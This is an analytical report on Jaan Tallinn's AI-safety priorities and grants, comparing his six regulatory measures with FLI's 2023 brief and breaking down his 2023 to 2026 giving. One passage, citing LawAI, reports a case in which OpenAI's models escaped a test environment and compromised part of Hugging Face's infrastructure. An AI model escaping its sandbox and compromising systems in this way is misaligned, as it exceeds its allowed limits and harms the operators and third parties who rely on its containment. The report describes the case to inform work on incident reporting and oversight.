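FLI's April 2023 brief is the closest thing to a detailed programme from Tallinn's circle in the grant year. The brief is FLI's rather than Tallinn's, but five of its seven recommendations have a counterpart among his six measures.

| Tallinn's measure (2024) | Nearest proposal in FLI's brief (2023) | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre certification | Outside auditors certify powerful models before release; labs assess the risks before they get large amounts of compute | FLI would check the model and the lab's plans, Tallinn the data centre |
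| Speed limits | None | |
| Liability laws | Developers of general-purpose AI pay for harm even if they were not careless | FLI specifies who pays |
| Labelling requirements | Chatbots disclose what they are; standards show where online content came from | Very little |
| Veto committees | National AI agencies with powers of enforcement | FLI wanted a permanent regulator |
| Global off-switches | Chips alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs | FLI's chips would raise an alarm, Tallinn's would stop |

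The Future of Life Institute went furthest beyond Tallinn's summary in its proposals on liability. It wanted developers and the companies that use their models to share responsibility when the developer had allowed the use. If a start-up built a booking agent on a lab's model and the agent caused $10 million of damage, but the start-up had only $1 million, the victims could collect the other $9 million from the lab. This would give the lab a reason to care who its customers were.

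Beyond the six, FLI wanted hidden watermarks in models, so that a developer could trace a leak like that of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023. It also called for much more public money for alignment, reliability and interpretability, and for at least 25% of the resources of any new national AI laboratory to go to safety. By its figures, private investors put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022, while only about 100 researchers worked full-time on safety.

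The overlap makes it more likely that Tallinn already favoured liability and labelling rules in 2023. It is weaker evidence about his view of speed limits, which FLI did not propose. FLI would have let a lab train a very large model after completing a risk assessment, while Tallinn wanted to ban such models outright.

### The charge that the measures are too soft

The critic who questioned Tallinn's investments in 2025 also thought his six measures would put almost no pressure on AI companies, because the measures were too complicated and companies would find the loopholes. The critic thought labelling was worth having but would not stop anyone from building dangerous systems. The critic also argued that boards, trusts and government institutes meant to oversee AI had repeatedly failed because the people they were supposed to restrain had influenced, restructured or ignored them, and that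 a veto committee would fail in the same way. Labs might even welcome certification and off-switches, the critic added, since they could cooperate with a long technical process and undermine it later.

Tallinn agreed that the page was "in bad need of an update", thanked the critic and forwarded the comments to the people drafting a new version. He did not defend the measures or say which of the objections he accepted.

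The criticism that the measures are too soft is strongest for veto committees. Tallinn's own earlier position strengthens it, because none of the six measures caps training. Certified data centres could enforce a cap, but somebody would still have to set one. The criticism is weaker for the off-switch, because a working switch would stop a lab whether or not the lab cooperated. The difficulty is getting one built and agreeing who controls it.

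The critic wanted Tallinn to fund local coalitions against the data centres of reckless AI companies, an approach that has also had mixed results. In *US data center critics pivot from moratoria to regulations*, Weinschenk (2026) reports that most bills to pause data-centre construction in the US have failed, and that Maine's governor vetoed one in April 2026. Opponents have turned to narrower bills, and some have passed, but they deal with matters such as electricity costs. These laws may make data centres more expensive without making the AI inside them safer.

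### What governments and labs have tried

Labelling has made the most progress in law. California has required some bots to identify themselves since 2019, and the EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Act also uses Tallinn's figure of 10²⁵ operations as a threshold, but companies may still train general-purpose models above it, subject to extra safety duties.

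FLI's request that governments keep records of AI incidents has also had some effect. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a case in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. Liability laws have met more resistance in the US, where the federal government tried repeatedly in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, according to the AI Now Institute.

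No government appears to have imposed a speed limit on AI or built a global off-switch, but Tallinn has continued to fund work that could make such controls possible. In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $598,000 from Tallinn and another donor, Dustin Moskovitz, for TamperSec, which works on secure hardware for verifying AI. SFF's sister company is also offering a prize for getting frontier labs to inspect one another, under independent supervision, for risks such as leaks and escapes from sandboxes. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, and a further $5 million if other donors contribute $10 million.

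## How far the 2023 grants matched the stated priorities

In 2023 Tallinn spent heavily on research and on testing AI models, and very little on campaigns for the pause he publicly called for. Tallinn posted an overview as jaan, and a reader listed his ten largest gifts beneath it. They total $14,015,000, just under a third of the $44 million.

The table below puts each gift in one category, based on the main work of the recipient or the project it supported. "Alignment research" includes related technical work on how AI systems behave.

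| Recipient | Gift | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $2,800,000 | Alignment research |
| Alignment Research Center, evaluations team | $1,846,000 | Model testing |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,733,000 | Community infrastructure |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 | Alignment research |
| Manifold Markets | $1,241,000 | Community infrastructure |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $1,159,000 | Non-AI |
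| Carnegie Mellon University, Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | $1,000,000 | Alignment research |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Tegmark group | $1,000,000 | Alignment research |
| Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 | Unclear |
| Center for AI Safety | $909,000 | Alignment research |

Alignment research received $7.0 million, half of the total. Community infrastructure received $3.0 million, for the forum LessWrong and a site where people bet play money on future events. Nothing in the top ten went mainly to governance or advocacy. The entry for Meridian Prime lists only "general support", which is too vague to classify.

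Two of these choices are debatable. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the Carnegie Mellon laboratory and the Center on Long-Term Risk mostly study how AI systems might cooperate or conflict, which is a different problem from making one system do what its developers want. Under a strict definition of alignment, only $1.9 million of the $7.0 million would count. The Center for AI Safety does technical research but also organised the extinction statement that Tallinn signed. If its grant counts as advocacy, advocacy's share of the top ten rises from zero to 6%.

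The ranking also counts each payment separately, so it leaves out FAR AI, a research organisation that received its money in several parts. By SFF's figures, Tallinn's grants to FAR AI totalled about $2.1 million over the year, which would put it second.

### Separating Tallinn's money from FLI's

The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps a running list of its recommendations, in which it credits every grant of the first 2023 round to Tallinn. That is wrong by about $5 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) includes a grant of $1,401,000 to the Alignment Research Center's testing team, which exactly explains the gap between SFF's figure and Tallinn's:

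$3,247,000 − $1,401,000 = $1,846,000

Six more of FLI's grants fit the first round in the same way. For example, SFF recommended $2,028,000 for FAR AI, which had already received a speculation grant of $170,000, and FLI paid the remaining $1,858,000. The seven grants add up to exactly $5,000,000, which looks like a budget FLI had fixed in advance. SFF's published recommendations for the round total $20.5 million, so Tallinn's part was about $15.5 million. SFF had expected the round to distribute about $10 million, according to its application notice.

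For the second round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund did split the grants by donor. It expected $21.29 million to go out in total:

| Part of the second-round total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants, paid by Tallinn | $9.62 million |
| SFF's recommendations, paid by Tallinn | $7.61 million |
| SFF's recommendations, paid by FLI | $1.55 million |
| Speculation grants and the MIT gift, above what SFF recommended | $2.51 million |
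| Total | $21.29 million |

Tallinn gave $1,000,000 directly to Max Tegmark's group at MIT, compared with the recommended $223,000. The $777,000 difference is part of the $2.51 million.

Tegmark is the president of FLI, but the money went to his university research group. Tallinn used his own discretion to fund research a few months after calling for a pause, and he gave more than four times what the evaluators thought right.

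### Whether the pause letter changed the grants

Applications for the first round closed in January 2023, before the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter, and applications for the second closed in June, after both. If these events had changed what Tallinn funded, governance and advocacy should have received a larger share of the money in the second round.

At first sight, the 2023 grants matched the stated priorities. The table leaves out Lightspeed, which had no counterpart in the first half of the year, and uses the amounts SFF recommended. It counts groups that work mainly on AI policy or on policy for extreme risks more broadly, such as GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

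| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | $20.54 million | $9.16 million |
| Governance, both donors | $1.23 million (6%) | $2.05 million (22%) |
| Governance, Tallinn's money only | At most $1.23 million of $15.54 million (8%) | $0.67 million of $7.61 million (9%) |
| Advocacy, all from Tallinn | $0 | $0.40 million (5% of his money) |

Governance's share nearly quadrupled, but FLI provided two-thirds of the governance money in the second round, including $769,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and $365,000 for The Future Society. The share of Tallinn's own money that went to governance hardly changed. He paid out somewhat more than these figures show, because speculation grants sometimes exceeded the recommendations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience kept $577,000 of his money, although the recommended grant from him was only $60,000, and in the first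 round GovAI kept $315,000 against a recommendation of $116,000.

Even the addition of advocacy funding in the second round is weak evidence that Tallinn had changed his mind. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) regularly changes its evaluators, and a new panel can choose different grants for a donor whose views have stayed the same. The applicants changed too. Nobody could have applied in January to campaign for the letter's demands, because the letter did not yet exist. SFF had also opened the second round to companies, so Tallinn could fund recipients that were not ordinary charities. The one advocacy grant in the table was made this way, through SFF's sister company.

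The letter also does not fall neatly between the rounds. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) dates it to 22 March. The first round's results came out more than five weeks later, and Austin (2023) shared them on a forum on 30 April in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*. The evaluators could revise their scores until their last meeting, and by then they probably knew about GPT-4 and the letter. Tallinn probably did too when he made his final adjustments. However, they could not fund a pause campaign that had not applied.

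### The grants closest to what he was asking for

Lightspeed's evaluators recommended the three grants that came closest to funding an AI pause: $88,900 for the Elmore AI Moratorium Movement, $30,000 for the Colbourn AGI Moratorium and $20,000 for PauseAI, a protest group. These total $138,900, or about 0.3% of Tallinn's giving for the year. In the same announcement, SecureBio and SecureDNA, which work on preventing engineered pandemics, received about ten times as much.

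The evaluators gave more to people who wanted to use the courts. A project on AI safety litigation received $404,200, one of the largest Lightspeed grants and nearly three times the pause grants combined. The Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, received $302,900. Litigation fits Tallinn's interest in liability, one of the six measures on his priorities page, although he may not have published that list by then. Lightspeed also gave $250,000 to the Campaign for Responsible AI.

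The largest advocacy grant went to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm. SFF's running list gives the amount as $420,000, the sum of two recommendations. The correct figure is $600,000, because an earlier speculation grant of that amount already exceeded that total.

Advocacy received about $990,000, counting the Action Fund, the Campaign for Responsible AI and the three pause projects. That is under 3% of the roughly $35 million that Tallinn contributed across the two announcements. Including the litigation project raises the share to 4%.

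Tallinn's grants for testing AI models matched his stated priorities much better. He said in April 2023 that he was interested in the Alignment Research Center's evaluations project, and his gift to it was his second largest of the year. In the second half of the year, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was due about $880,000 from him. Such tests could support the kind of regulation he wanted, but none of this money paid anyone to demand a limit on training.

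### Why advocacy received so little

Tallinn did not pick most of these grants himself, and the choice of evaluators makes a large difference to how much an applicant receives. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its evaluators into panels, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists what each one recommended. The main panel recommended $12,000 for Encode, an advocacy group founded by students, while a panel with a special interest in freedom recommended $504,000.

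But delegation is only a partial excuse. SFF's method favours projects that excite even one evaluator, so a single enthusiast among the six could have secured a large grant for a pause campaign. Tallinn was also free to overrule the result, as he did for MIT. The gifts to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Carnegie Mellon laboratory and Meridian Prime appear in neither round's list of grants. Together with the MIT gift, they total $5.8 million that the S-process did not direct, at least $4.8 million of which went to research. Other advisers may have suggested some of these gifts, but SFF's evaluators cannot have been the reason they went to research instead of campaigns.

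US charity law limits how much an ordinary charity may lobby and bars it from supporting candidates for office. US law also bars foreign nationals, presumably including Tallinn, from paying for election campaigns. The charity rules would explain why he paid the Action Fund through a company. They do much less to explain the size of the pause grants, since a charity is free to tell the public that AI is dangerous and that developers should stop.

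A shortage of applicants is a more convincing explanation, at least for the first half of the year. PauseAI began in the spring of 2023, and a new volunteer group would have struggled to spend $1 million well. The best-known organisation calling for a pause was FLI, which had enough money to donate in both rounds. Advocacy can also be cheap, as with FLI's letter, which drew more than 33,000 signatures. A small budget share therefore does not prove that Tallinn thought the work unimportant. The explanation is weaker for the second half of the year, when several campaigns had applied and received tens of thousands of dollars each.

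Habit probably mattered as well. Of the six top-ten recipients whose grants came through the SFF rounds, five had received Tallinn's money through SFF in 2021 or 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk received $1,218,000 in 2021 and $1,327,000 in 2023. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which plans how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, had received three grants before the $1,159,000 it received in 2023. There is no sign that Tallinn had promised to renew any of these grants, but organisations with staff to pay tend to apply again, and evaluators know their work. If a donor changes his priorities in March, most of his applicants will still be organisations that suited the old ones.

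Grants outside SFF's announcements may include some advocacy, but there is little room for it. The two rounds account for about $35.3 million of Tallinn's $44 million, the three large gifts outside them for another $4.8 million, and software and administration for $0.8 million. This leaves about $3 million, though the figure could be off if he paid some grants in a different year. No single gift in that remainder can exceed $909,000, or it would be in the top ten. Even if all of it had gone to advocacy, the advocacy total would have been about $4 million, or 9% of his giving. Any political spending that he did not count towards his pledge would be additional, but nothing in his overview suggests there was any.

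The shortage of applicants and the tendency to fund earlier recipients again therefore best explain the gap between the grants and the stated priorities. Neither explains the MIT gift, which suggests that Tallinn still wanted to fund research in 2023 while he campaigned for more time to do it.

### What he funded afterwards

Later rounds help test these explanations. If advocacy's share was small in 2023 because hardly any suitable groups existed, it should have grown as more formed. The table counts only groups whose main work is campaigning or lobbying on AI.

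| Year | Advocacy groups counted | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, both rounds and Lightspeed | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Campaign for Responsible AI, three pause projects | $0.99 million | 3% |
| 2024, main round | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Center for AI Policy, AI Policy Institute, Encode, The Midas Project | $2.13 million | 11% |
| 2025, main round | AI Policy Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode | $2.92 million | 9% |

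The share roughly tripled. In 2024, the Action Fund alone received $1,621,000 in the main round and another $1 million outside it. The 2025 share would rise to 13% if it included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that had turned to campaigning for an international halt, although most of the institute's $1.6 million depended on other donors matching it.

The shortage of applicants could explain this growth, but a change of mind could explain it equally well, since Tallinn said in the spring of 2024 that he was moving from safety research to more direct action. He was the only donor in the 2024 and 2025 main rounds, so FLI's money does not affect those figures.

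About $29.4 million (86%) of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025 went to AI, and about $2.6 million went to biosecurity. These figures are estimates because many groups work on more than one problem. They confirm that AI dominated Tallinn's giving, but the AI category includes both research on models and campaigns against training them, so the figures cannot show whether he was paying to slow AI development.

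His support for controls on chips changed more sharply than his support for advocacy. In 2023 Lightspeed recommended $41,000 for Amodo Design, an engineering company. In 2024 Tallinn gave Amodo $1,094,000 in a special SFF round for hardware that could enforce rules on how people use AI chips. He put $2.7 million into that round and another $900,000 into similar work outside it. The 2024 grants were much closer to the certified data centres and off-switches on his priorities page than anything he is known to have funded in 2023.

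Campaigners for a pause waited longer for a large grant. SFF's recommendations for 2024 and 2025 do not include PauseAI. In 2026 the fund recommended that Tallinn give $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global, about 50 times the group's 2023 grant, and $38,000 to its German branch. Moskovitz, the other donor in that round, was to add $480,000 for PauseAI Global.
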